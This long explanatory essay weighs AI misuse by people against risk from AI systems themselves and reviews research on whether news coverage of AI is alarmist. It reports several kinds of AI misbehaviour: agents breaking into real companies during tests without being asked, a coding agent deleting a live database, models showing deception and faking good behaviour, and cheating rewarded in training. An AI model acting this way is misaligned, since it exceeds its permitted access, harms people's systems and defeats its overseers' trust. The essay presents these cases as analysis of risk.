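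Lazar and colleagues also argue that, historically, the greatest risks have come from people who used technology to gain wealth and power. This history is a good reason to worry about AI companies and governments, but it is weaker evidence about the risk from AI agents, because earlier technologies such as the steam engine and the printing press could not choose what to do next.

Finally, they argued that the risk from people was more urgent because it would come earlier. They thought most signatories of the extinction statement expected runaway AI to require a major scientific advance that nobody could foresee. If runaway AI was that far off, they reasoned, it made sense to deal with people first.

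So far, events have happened in roughly the predicted order. Anthropic reported the criminal who used Claude for extortion in August 2025, and its earliest disclosed case of a model entering outside systems during a test dates from January 2026. One company's disclosures are limited evidence, and the test did much less damage than the criminal. But the two were only months apart, which is too little time to solve one problem before starting on the other.

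### If AI is a normal technology

Narayanan later made a broader case with the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world, but over decades and under human control.

They start from the claim that AI helps or harms mainly when people use it, and that people adopt it slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. One example is a program that the company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Experiences like this make hospitals careful about adopting AI.

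They also argue that organizations give a system important work only after it has done minor work well. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

An AI system might fake good behaviour until it had enough power to stop. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but they regard this as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI systems to help detect deception. A misaligned system that escaped detection would still face many of the defences that banks, power companies and software firms use against criminals.

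For these reasons, Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that its true probability may be zero and that research could show whether it is. The same was true of an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2 percent chance in early 2025 of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements lowered that chance to nearly zero. The risk of nuclear war is different, because no measurement now could show whether a war will happen. Narayanan and Kapoor are more concerned about people and organizations using AI for their own ends, and about the unemployment, inequality, surveillance and concentrated power that may follow.

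They don't offer probabilities of their own. An insurer can price a car policy because it has records of millions of accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the cards. Nobody has a comparable record or model for AI catastrophes, so they think cost-benefit calculations that use such probabilities can't guide policy. This is a serious objection to the Delphi figures, but it applies equally to a very low estimate.

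The events of 2026 support parts of their case. The test break-ins did little damage, and ordinary network security would have prevented all four of Anthropic's cases. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing, and cautious customers can't reject a system that hasn't been offered to them yet. Customers aren't always cautious either, as was clear when a coding agent deleted Jason Lemkin's live database. And Anthropic's checks before release, the kind the argument relies on to find misbehaviour early, had not revealed how reckless its models could be.

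Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis because much of it is secret and it has its own dynamics. That is a large omission, since the strike on the school in Minab is among the deadliest known events in which AI may have played a part.

Richards and colleagues give another reason to doubt that AI would destroy humanity. People mine the metals, build the chips and run the power stations that AI needs, so a superintelligent system would have reason to keep people alive. This argument counts against deliberate extermination only until machines can do all that work, and it is much less reassuring about a system that destroys something vital while carrying out a badly chosen task.

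### An insider's estimate of extinction

Some of the people who build the most capable models are far more worried. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Hubinger added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligent systems. Samuel Marks, who leads another team there, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned.

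Even a 1 percent chance of everyone's death, much lower than Hubinger's estimate, amounts to about 80 million expected deaths. That is far more than anyone attributes to fraud, wrongful arrests or all the known AI incidents together. Someone who accepts Hubinger's estimate should therefore regard AI itself as the greater danger, even if people cause 99 of every 100 incidents.

There are reasons to be cautious about Hubinger's number. It covers ten years, while the near term is about five. A 10 percent risk spread evenly over a decade would be about 5 percent in the first five years, and less if the danger grows as systems become more capable. The number is also a personal judgement, not the result of a model. Forecasters in one tournament put the chance of extinction from AI over the whole century at roughly 3 percent.

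Such judgements also shift with the wording of the question. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers in which the typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe. The typical answer was 10 percent when the question was specifically about people losing control of advanced AI, even though the narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it.

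Hubinger has better information than most forecasters because he works with models before the public sees them. He may also belong to a self-selected group, since people who worry about alignment are most likely to make a career of it. Neither point shows whether 10 percent is too high or too low.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) breaks such a disaster into steps. Something has to go wrong, the effects have to spread, people have to fail to stop them, and humanity has to be unable to recover. Each step needs its own evidence. The incidents of 2026 are good evidence that capable models can start doing something harmful and get past some barriers. They provide much less evidence about whether the effects could spread worldwide, and almost none about whether people could recover.

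### When nobody has to want the harm

The rogue-human argument rests on the assumption that harm requires a person who wants it, or is at least careless enough to start it. AI agents weaken that assumption. Marks pointed out that models from several developers had broken into real companies "even though no one asked them to do this". People had told the models to hack, but only practice targets.

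Misuse grows with the number of people who want to do harm and how much each can do, while reckless behaviour by agents can grow with all use, including use by people with ordinary aims. Suppose criminals use AI to attempt 100,000 break-ins a month, while honest customers give agents 100 million tasks, one in 10,000 of which leads to an attempted break-in nobody wanted. Agents then account for 10,000 attempts, a tenth as many as criminals. If honest use grows twentyfold and nothing else changes, agents account for 200,000, twice as many as criminals.

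These figures are invented, and nobody has published the real rate for ordinary use. Developers might also make agents more careful, and cheaper agents would attract more criminals. The example shows only that misuse can be the larger problem today and stop being so before 2030.

AI agents can cause harm without a malicious person directing them, but an institution still has to decide how much access an agent gets and who monitors it. Sienicki and Sienicki treat misalignment, misuse, organizational failure and competition as separate routes to disaster that can interact, and they point out that the same safeguards may not work for all of them.

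### Remedies for one risk or for both

Some safeguards work against both people and AI systems. A hospital that repairs flaws in its software is harder to break into, whether the intruder is a criminal or an AI agent that has exceeded its instructions. Companies that screen orders for the ingredients of biological weapons can stop a dangerous order whether a person or an AI system placed it. Giving an agent access only to the files it needs limits both the damage it can do by mistake and what an outsider can steal by taking it over.

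Narayanan and Kapoor recommend several other measures that would help no matter how AI develops, including early-warning systems, mandatory reporting of harmful incidents and legal protection for whistleblowers. Richards and colleagues expect nearly everyone to agree that autonomous AI should not be part of the chain of command for nuclear weapons.

Many remedies reduce the risk from people or the risk from AI, but not both. Calling a supplier to confirm new bank details can stop fraud, and stricter rules on face-recognition arrests protect innocent people, but neither would restrain an AI agent that had escaped from a test. Removing training tasks that reward cheating should make agents less reckless, but it does little about fraud. A model that follows its user's wishes more faithfully is also more useful to a dishonest user, unless it refuses to help.

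The hardest choices concern measures that reduce one risk and increase another. A government could require licences for powerful models and forbid companies to release them for public download. That would make it easier to watch for a misaligned system and might keep dangerous tools from terrorists. But it would also leave a few companies and governments in control of powerful AI, and the Delphi panel put the chance of catastrophe from concentrated power at 18 percent. Open publication spreads that power and helps defenders study the models, but nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

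People who agree that humans are the greater danger may still disagree about licensing, depending on which humans they mainly fear. Fear of criminals and terrorists is a reason to support licensing, while fear of the companies and governments that control AI is a reason to oppose licensing.

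## How much news coverage of AI is alarmist

Much of what the public knows about the dangers of AI comes from the news, since few people read incident databases or expert surveys. Critics say the news exaggerates those dangers. Studies of thousands of articles and headlines suggest that frightening coverage is common but makes up a minority of the total. It is harder to say how much of it is alarmist, because a frightening report can be accurate.

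### Topic, tone, frame and agenda setting

An article's *topic* is its subject, and its *tone* is how favourable or unfavourable it is. In *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019) distinguish the topic from the *frame*, the perspective from which an article presents it. They quote the communication scholar Robert Entman, who defines framing as making some aspects of a subject more prominent in a way that promotes a particular causal explanation, moral judgement or remedy.

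Suppose a hospital starts using an AI scheduling program without a trial, and the program wrongly cancels 300 operations overnight. Two newspapers might run these headlines:

- *Rogue AI cancels 300 operations*
- *Hospital that skipped software trial cancels 300 operations*

Both headlines cover the same topic in a negative tone, so both would count equally in a tally of negative headlines. But the first blames the software, which suggests restraining AI, while the second blames the managers, which suggests a rule about testing. Headlines about the strike on the school in Minab differed in much the same way.

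*Agenda setting* is the influence of news on which subjects people consider important. Suppose both newspapers covered the cancellations for a week without mentioning that staff shortages cancel far more operations. Their readers might conclude that software was the hospital's main problem, even if every article was accurate.

### When alarming news is alarmist

Alarming news gives people reason to worry, while alarmist news presents a threat as larger, nearer or more certain than the evidence allows. For example, a report that a program cancelled 300 operations is alarming, but adding that AI is about to shut down the country's hospitals would make it alarmist.

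Most researchers have measured tone or fear, which can be done without checking claims against the evidence. Their results therefore show how much coverage is gloomy or frightening, but not how much of it is wrong.

### Coverage before ChatGPT

Chuan and colleagues examined 399 articles about AI that five American newspapers published between 2009 and 2018. The most common main topic was business and the economy, and 65 percent of the articles cited somebody from a company. Slightly more articles mentioned a benefit (53 percent) than a risk (48 percent). Journalists were fairly specific about risks such as misuse and job losses, but vague about threats to human existence.

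*Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes Fast and Horvitz's analysis of 30 years of New York Times coverage, which found growing concern about losing control of AI as well as hope for benefits in areas such as health care.

*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) covers the last full year before ChatGPT in more detail. Three graduate students read 208 articles published between July 2021 and June 2022 in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal. Benefits were more prominent in 46 percent of the articles and drawbacks in 37 percent. The Wall Street Journal was the most favourable to AI and The Washington Post the most critical.

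Vicsek and colleagues call the coverage cautious because it more often described AI as disappointing than as revolutionary. Nine in ten articles focused on the present, and over half mentioned AI's limitations. Only a few mentioned a threat to humanity, and only five mentioned mass job losses. The study can't show whether the press has become alarmist since ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

### Tone since ChatGPT

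Comparing AI coverage with other news is the best way to tell whether journalists are especially negative about AI. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) compares 8,924 articles about AI with 4,000 articles mainly about other subjects, all from the same 12 English-language news organizations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. The AI articles were published between January 2022 and September 2024. Two language models judged the tone of each article.

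In North America, an article about AI had a 33 percent chance of being negative, compared with 41 percent for other articles. In the other three regions, the chance was 13 to 15 percent for articles about AI, but other news was also negative much less often there.

Piper and Pearman also had the models identify the lesson each article implied. North American articles about AI were 15 percentage points more likely than those from elsewhere to carry a cautionary lesson, for instance about risk, greed or bias. The gap shrank to 5 points after they adjusted for the more negative tone of North American articles. So most of the difference reflects that negative tone, but some of it seems specific to AI.

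The comparison group came from articles that the search for "AI" had found but that were about other subjects, including false matches such as Air India, so it wasn't a random sample of all news. Even so, the result counts against the idea that North American journalists cover AI more negatively than other subjects.

Coverage became more negative after ChatGPT launched. *An Alien in the Newsroom* (Sanguinetti and Palomo, 2024) examined 1,682 headlines from the six months before and after the launch, drawn from five national and five regional newspapers in Europe and the United States. Headlines about AI rose from 273 to 1,409. Negative sentiment rose by 59 percent and positive sentiment fell by 26 percent, although positive headlines still outnumbered negative ones.

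Sanguinetti and Palomo wanted to measure "AI anxiety", which is more specific than tone. They define it as the feeling that AI is an alien force, independent of the people who make it. Their index combines nine features of a headline. For example, a headline scores higher if it presents AI as the one acting, mentions a danger such as an uprising, refers to an uncertain future, or names few real people and places.

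The index rose by 11 percent overall after ChatGPT's launch. It rose by 61 percent in the regional newspapers but fell by 7 percent in the national ones. Sanguinetti and Palomo suggest that newsrooms with little experience of AI rushed to cover it. The Münchner Merkur, a regional newspaper in Munich, published about 38 times as many AI headlines as before. But such a large increase means there were very few earlier headlines to compare, and Sanguinetti and Palomo acknowledge that small numbers may have distorted the results.

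The index also doesn't cleanly separate anxiety from other features of a headline. Headlines score higher if they are easy to read or use pronouns, because both are typical of clickbait. "AI breaks into software company" would score for presenting AI as the actor. That might have been misleading in 2023, but it fairly describes what happened in July 2026.

### Fear in the headlines

Samuel, Khanna and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim that the press spreads fear. In *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence Phobia!*, they analyzed nearly 70,000 headlines and found "a persistent presence of emotionally negative and fear-laden language", which they believe harms AI research and could lead to bad regulation.

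An earlier version of the work, *Fear of Artificial Intelligence?* (2024), describes the method. The headlines appeared on Google News from November 2020 to February 2024. Human annotators read a random sample of 12,000 and marked 1,284, or about 11 percent, as likely to cause fear.

That count is generous because the annotators included anything that might evoke "fear, worry, anxiety, or concern". They marked one headline about OpenAI aiming to create AI as smart as humans with money from Microsoft. Some readers may well find that worrying, but it accurately describes the company's goal. Because the definition is so broad, 11 percent is probably closer to an upper limit on the share of alarmist headlines in this sample than to an estimate of it.

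Samuel and colleagues think frightening headlines can do harm even if they make up a small share of coverage. In the earlier version they compare these headlines to a pinch of cyanide in a large bowl of rice. The comparison is a fair warning against relying on averages, but it assumes that the headlines are harmful, which counting them can't show. Researchers would have to measure what people believe before and after they see such coverage, as they have done with a panel of Dutch citizens.

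The judgement that the fear is excessive also rests on the earlier version's claim that AI is no more dangerous than a mathematics textbook, because everything depends on how people use it. Anyone who accepts this will see every report of danger from AI itself as a distortion. But OpenAI's agents took actions of their own, which textbooks don't do.

### Which dangers the press covers

Coverage can also mislead by concentrating on the wrong dangers. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examines 31,252 articles about AI from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, published between January 2022 and October 2024. A language model found at least one negative effect of AI in 12,385 of them, about 40 percent, and sorted the effects into the seven categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository.

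In each country, between 31 and 39 percent of these articles covered misuse. Coverage of economic, cultural and environmental harm ranged from 25 percent of articles in Israel to 45 percent in South Africa. Failures and dangerous behaviour of AI systems themselves were covered most often in Israel and the United States, in about a fifth of articles. This category includes ordinary unreliability as well as loss of control, so extinction can account for only part of it. At least until late 2024, articles about AI's harms covered what people do with AI more than machines escaping control.

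The sample leaves out much of the quality press. Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only 17.5 percent of the articles on their list, partly because many were behind paywalls.

In the United States, the choice of dangers also varied with an outlet's politics.

| Type of harm | Left-leaning outlets | Right-leaning outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 36% | 43% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 25% | 36% |
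| Economic, cultural and environmental harm | 37% | 26% |
| Misinformation | 22% | 21% |

*Share of each group's articles on AI harms that covered each type. An article can cover several. From Allaham and colleagues.*

The right-leaning group contains only about 460 articles, and the two groups can cover very different stories even where their percentages are similar. Coverage of misuse in right-leaning outlets included the government making AI "woke", while left-leaning outlets wrote about AI spreading far-right conspiracy theories. Right-leaning articles about discrimination described chatbots biased against conservatives, while left-leaning ones described mortgage software that turned down applicants of color. Coverage of the safety of AI systems focused on mass harm and extinction in right-leaning outlets and on unreliable safeguards in left-leaning ones.

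Hansen (2026), in *Woke AI is a big threat to free speech*, found that Fox News, the largest conservative American news outlet, presented the risk from AI mainly as a threat from China, overreach by the left, and something for individuals to deal with themselves. Hansen calls this a "red-techno scare", a new form of anti-communism. In this framing, AI is frightening because of who might control it, and the natural remedy is to beat China rather than to regulate American companies.

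Conservative commentators have since become more divided. Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative media, collected examples from mid-2026. They include the podcaster Megyn Kelly, who said there was too little discussion of the "existential threat" from AI, and a Fox contributor who sympathized with graduates worried about their job prospects. These examples don't show how common such views are.

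### More incidents, but not a larger share

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, tracks bad news about AI. According to its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. The monitor was adding an average of about 330 reports a month in 2025, according to *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*, a trade article published that August by Anti-Corruption Report. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes, some of which are gaining attention relative to others.

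The number of reports about AI's dangers can rise while their share of AI news falls, because AI news overall has grown even faster. People who follow the news would still see more bad stories than before. The share is therefore a better measure than the total of whether coverage has become more negative, though the total better reflects how often the public hears about AI's dangers.

Neither figure measures only harm. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the OECD's software searches a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day. It counts both incidents, in which harm has occurred, and *hazards*, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm. On 5 December 2026, the monitor's new hazards included a warning by Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, that unregulated AI could cause human extinction within years. Another was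 based partly on Samsung's plan to show a humanoid robot at a trade fair. If prominent people issue more warnings and journalists report them, the count goes up even if AI does no more damage.

### Why the results conflict

Some of the disagreement comes from studying headlines instead of whole articles. Editors write headlines to attract attention, and *Fear of Artificial Intelligence?* reviews earlier research that found articles often contradict or tone down their headlines. Full texts are therefore a better guide to what journalists reported, though headlines better reflect what people see as they scroll.

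The results also depend on the software used to measure tone. Some programs count the words in a headline that appear on lists of positive and negative words, so they can easily misclassify it. Sanguinetti and Palomo give the example of "Artificial intelligence to detect breast cancer in the poorest women", which is good news but contains the words "cancer" and "poorest". When Samuel and colleagues ran three such programs on their headlines, two gave a slightly positive average and the third a slightly negative one.

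A fourth program classed 40 percent of the same headlines as negative. That figure isn't directly comparable with Piper and Pearman's 33 percent for North America, because the program had only two categories, positive and negative, while Piper and Pearman also allowed "neutral". A routine product announcement could therefore count as negative in one study and neutral in the other.

Human readers make fewer mistakes of this kind, but even they find fear hard to judge. Vicsek and colleagues' coders generally agreed well, but their questions were mainly factual, such as whether an article mentioned a cost. Whether a headline would frighten somebody is a matter of opinion. Samuel and colleagues tested a ready-made program for detecting fearmongering on 2,568 headlines, half of which their annotators had marked as frightening. The program agreed with the annotators 66 percent of the time, compared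 with about 50 percent for guessing.

The choice of outlets can also change the result. PR Newswire, which distributes companies' press releases, was among the largest sources in Samuel and colleagues' collection. Press releases are rarely frightening, so including them would lower the share of fearful headlines. Allaham and colleagues excluded such sites.

None of the three large collections of news coverage extends past October 2024, so they don't cover the events that have since made AI more alarming. Almost two years after that date, the developers disclosed that their models had broken into real companies. Coverage in late 2026 may well be more frightening, and some of the increase would be justified.

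### Comparing coverage with measured risk

To show that coverage is alarmist, researchers would have to compare it with the actual danger. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains why a count of reported incidents is not enough to measure that danger. The count can rise because AI does more harm per use, because more people use it, or because journalists pay more attention. The framework therefore estimates harm and use separately.

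Suppose that over two years robotaxis drive ten times as many miles, injure three times as many people and appear in six times as many frightening articles. The risk per mile has fallen by 70 percent, but injuries have tripled, and there are twice as many frightening articles per injury. A critic could call the coverage excessive because riding in a robotaxi has become safer, while a journalist could answer that more people are getting hurt.

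Researchers can already collect some of these numbers. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses California's records of self-driving car mileage, and uses Google search data to adjust for changes in public attention. Its measure of deepfake software use is much rougher, because it relies on how many users of the code-sharing site GitHub have bookmarked the programs.

A study of alarmism would also need people to read the articles and compare their claims with what was known on the day of publication. They could record separately whether each article overstated how large a threat was, how soon it might arrive or how certain it was. For balance, they should also record understatements.

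This works for crashes and fraud, but nobody can look up the true probability of an AI catastrophe. Estimates for the period to 2030 run from a small fraction of 1 percent to more than 20 percent, partly because forecasters define catastrophe differently. Readers could still check whether an article gives the source of its estimate, the outcome and period covered, and any disagreement among experts. "AI will wipe us out, scientists warn" would fail this test. An article reporting that one Anthropic researcher puts the risk of extinction above 10 percent within a decade could pass if it also mentioned the much lower estimates.

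Finally, the study would have to look for harms that the press missed, because a sample of only published articles can reveal exaggeration but not neglect. News-based databases contain too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few slow or widespread harms, according to *A pragmatic classification framework*. The AI Incident Database lists political bias, conflicts of interest and guesses about what readers want as factors that can affect which incidents get reported.

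### Repeating what the industry says

Critics on several sides accuse journalists of repeating whatever AI companies tell them. Vicsek and colleagues found some support for this in hopeful coverage. Benefits dominated in 71 percent of articles that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product described, compared with 12 percent of articles that quoted no such people. The sources may not have caused the whole difference, because a reporter who is already investigating a scandal is more likely to call the product's critics. Reporters could also be sceptical without quoting independent sources. At The New York Times, 38 percent of the articles that quoted only interested parties still emphasized costs, compared with 7 percent at The Wall Street Journal.

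Frightening claims can also benefit companies. *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public*, an essay published by the online education company DeepLearning.AI, accuses big AI companies of calling AI dangerous in order to block free products that compete with theirs. Sanguinetti and Palomo cite Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres's argument that promises of utopia and warnings of apocalypse are "two sides of the same coin", because both distract from the harm companies are doing now.

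Exaggeration often starts before a journalist is involved. *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication* (2025) cites research showing that exaggeration in universities' press releases predicts exaggeration in the news that follows. Much of the most dramatic language about AI in 2023 also came from prominent people rather than reporters. One example in *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch* (2025) is historian Yuval Noah Harari's claim that new AI tools "threaten the survival of human civilisation".

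Journalists can reply that a warning from an insider is news. In 2023 the heads of three leading developers said that their technology might cause human extinction, and ignoring them would have kept something important from the public. Insiders may also know things that outsiders cannot find out, as the break-ins of 2026 showed. Allaham and colleagues also point out that journalists are independent of the companies and have exposed serious harms themselves, including the Dutch child benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud.

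The reply justifies reporting a warning, but not leaving out what people need to judge it. The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria*, a hostile opinion piece, criticizes national coverage of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic for not mentioning how briefly he had worked there. His short stay affects how much he could have learned inside the company, though it doesn't make him wrong. A chief executive's financial interest in making a product sound powerful is also relevant, though it doesn't make a warning false. A reporter can include such facts in a sentence or two, along with the evidence for the warning and the views of experts who reject it.

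## What frightening messages about AI do to people's beliefs

Frightening news about AI can make people worry more, think a disaster is more likely, want stricter rules for AI companies, or take action, such as writing to a politician. Each of these reactions can occur without the others. For example, someone may put the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in ten but rarely feel worried, and a voter may tell a pollster that AI needs strict rules but take no action.

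*Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports on a YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults, conducted for Yahoo News in October 2025. In the survey, 53 percent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, yet 85 percent of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. These answers are compatible, because giving up a chatbot would do almost nothing to make extinction less likely. Whether people use AI is therefore a poor test of whether they mean what they say about its dangers.

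### The distraction hypothesis

The *distraction hypothesis* is the claim that attention to extinction or loss of control reduces attention to harms AI is already causing. Timnit Gebru and her co-authors made a similar complaint about the open letter of 2023. As a claim about audiences, it can be set out in three steps:

1. People have a limited amount of concern to give to the dangers of AI.
2. Stories about extinction take up more of it.
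3. Concern about present harms, such as biased decisions and deepfakes, therefore falls.

The conclusion follows only if people are already as worried as they can be. Most people don't think about AI very often, so they may be capable of more concern. Frightening stories could even make them more worried about present harms, because a reader who decides that AI companies are risking everyone's lives has less reason to trust the products those companies already sell.

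Some versions of the argument are about institutions. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the claim that talk of extinction also feeds hype and investment, and replies that ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. Experiments on ordinary readers can't settle whether such talk distracts lawmakers.

### Three experiments with headlines

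*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the hypothesis on 10,800 people in three online experiments between February and June 2024. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, preregistered all three experiments, recording their hypotheses and methods before collecting the data. This makes it harder to look for a convenient result afterwards.

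Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about its present dangers, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

In the first study, 3,000 Americans rated AI's "capability" of causing various outcomes. That question didn't separate what AI could do from what it would do, so in the second study 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons answered separate questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how great its impact would be. In the third study, 4,800 Americans answered questions about capability, likelihood and impact.

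The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third, about a quarter of the distance between one answer and the next.

The distraction hypothesis predicts that ratings of present harms should have fallen.

| Rating of present harms | Study | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
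|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

*From Hoes and Gilardi*

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually take a p-value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. They could expect three or four to pass that threshold by chance, so they adjusted the p-values upwards.

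Six of the seven changes are increases, though only the first is statistically clear. The exception, a fall of 0.42 points in the second study, narrowly misses statistical significance and is the best evidence for distraction in the data. When Hoes and Gilardi asked the same question in the larger third study, they found a slight increase. The published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so a fall of more than about 0.2 points among Americans is unlikely. But the third study included no British participants, so Hoes and Gilardi couldn't check whether the earlier fall had come from them.

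Participants in the third study also thought that present harms were more likely than existential ones, and that AI was more capable of causing present harms. They rated the potential impact of the two about equally.

In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said that talking about distant dangers doesn't necessarily make people less alert to existing ones. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the rogue-human argument, responded to the study by saying that he had been wrong about this kind of distraction, though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier.

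### What five headlines can't show

Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's main test rated capability, likelihood and impact, but Hoes and Gilardi describe the results as "concern", and the university's announcement says that people are "much more worried" about present risks. Someone can think AI is very likely to spread misinformation without being much bothered by it. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how likely people think the risks are than of how worried they are.

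The rating scales also let participants give every danger the top score, which makes it hard to detect a limit on people's total concern. A stricter test would ask people to divide 100 points, or a fixed budget, among the dangers. Hoes and Gilardi did ask for rankings in their first two studies, but their published test of the distraction hypothesis uses the ratings.

A single reading also can't reproduce the effect of years of news. Participants in the extinction group read five headlines in addition to whatever they already knew about AI. In the news, one story may replace another, because an editor who runs an interview about extinction may have no room for a report on faulty welfare software. Readers who are able to worry about both might then never hear about the software. To test this, researchers could give one group ten stories about present harms and another group five of those plus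 five about extinction, then compare the groups after several months.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat AI systems as human, makes a similar distinction. It takes Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against a simple version of the claim that frightening messages distract individuals, but treats the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question.

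Repeated surveys of the same people can detect slower changes. *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?* (Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues, 2025) combined a survey of this kind in the Netherlands with a computer analysis of Dutch news about ChatGPT. A *moral panic* is a wave of public alarm out of proportion to the threat, and critics often blame the news for starting one. The researchers examined whether news coverage of ChatGPT increased and became more negative over time, whether the public's view of ChatGPT's effect on society changed in the same way, and whether the two were connected.

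The connection between how much coverage people see and how much their views change matters most. If coverage and opinion both became gloomier, but heavy readers changed no more than light readers, the news would be an unlikely cause. Even a clear connection would leave some doubt, because people choose what to read, and those who are already worried may look for more stories about AI. An experiment that assigns headlines at random avoids this problem, but it measures effects over minutes instead of months.

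Ordinary polls are even harder to interpret. In September 2026, after a week of public warnings about AI, YouGov published an article titled *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. The warnings may have caused the increase, but so may the news that summer that AI agents had broken into real companies.

Even the direction of a trend can be unclear. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a 2025 paper partly written at the Seismic Foundation, reports that concern about losing control of AI held steady at about 60 percent across several polls, including the foundation's own. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reports a fall from 67 to 36 percent in two years and cites the same foundation. A gap this large suggests that the figures come from different questions.

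### Fear with and without something to do

Psychologists call a message a *fear appeal* if it describes a threat in order to change what people do. The best-known theory of how fear appeals work is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992.

According to Witte, people first judge whether a threat is serious and could affect them. They ignore the message if they think the threat is minor or couldn't affect them. If they are frightened, they consider whether anything would reduce the danger and whether they could do it themselves. They tend to take an effective step if they see one, and otherwise deal with the fear instead, for example by avoiding the subject or deciding that the messenger is exaggerating.

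Under this theory, a warning about carbon monoxide works well because people can buy an alarm the same day. A parent who reads about a chatbot encouraging self-harm can at least check what their child is using. Someone who reads that a superintelligent system may kill everyone has no comparable step to take, since signing a petition may seem absurdly small next to the threat. The theory predicts that extinction messages will alarm people but move few of them to act, unless the messages include a believable remedy.

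In 2015 the psychologist Melanie Tannenbaum and her colleagues combined the results of 127 papers on fear appeals. They found that frightening messages had a moderate effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour, and a larger one when the message also told people that they could do something effective. They found no circumstances in which such messages backfired, so the evidence that frightening messages lead to avoidance is weaker than the evidence for including a remedy. Much of this research concerns health, where one person can often reduce their own risk, which nobody can do with human extinction.

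Climate change is a closer comparison because it also needs collective action. Anthropocene Magazine's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024) describes an experiment by nearly 250 researchers with 59,000 participants. Messages about dire consequences raised people's willingness to share climate information on social media by 12 percent, more than any other message did. But the same messages lowered support for tree planting across the whole sample and for climate policy among sceptics.

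Discussion may help people act on their alarm. CAST's *How the People’s Emergency Briefing turns environmental concern into civic action* (2026) evaluates local screenings in Britain of a 50-minute film about the climate and nature crisis, most of them followed by a discussion. The share of people who were extremely worried about climate change rose from 68 to 83 percent, and 87 percent said they felt more motivated to act. Of the people who answered the survey within 80 minutes of the start, 59 percent intended to contact a politician, compared with 74 percent of those who answered after more than two hours.

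Witte's theory predicts this if discussion helps people see what they can do. But people who stay for two hours are probably keener to begin with, and the evaluation had no comparison group of similar people who hadn't seen the film. CAST, a British research centre, also carried it out with the campaign's own team. Still, the results show that alarm and motivation can rise together in a sympathetic audience, which is some evidence against the idea that fear simply paralyses people.

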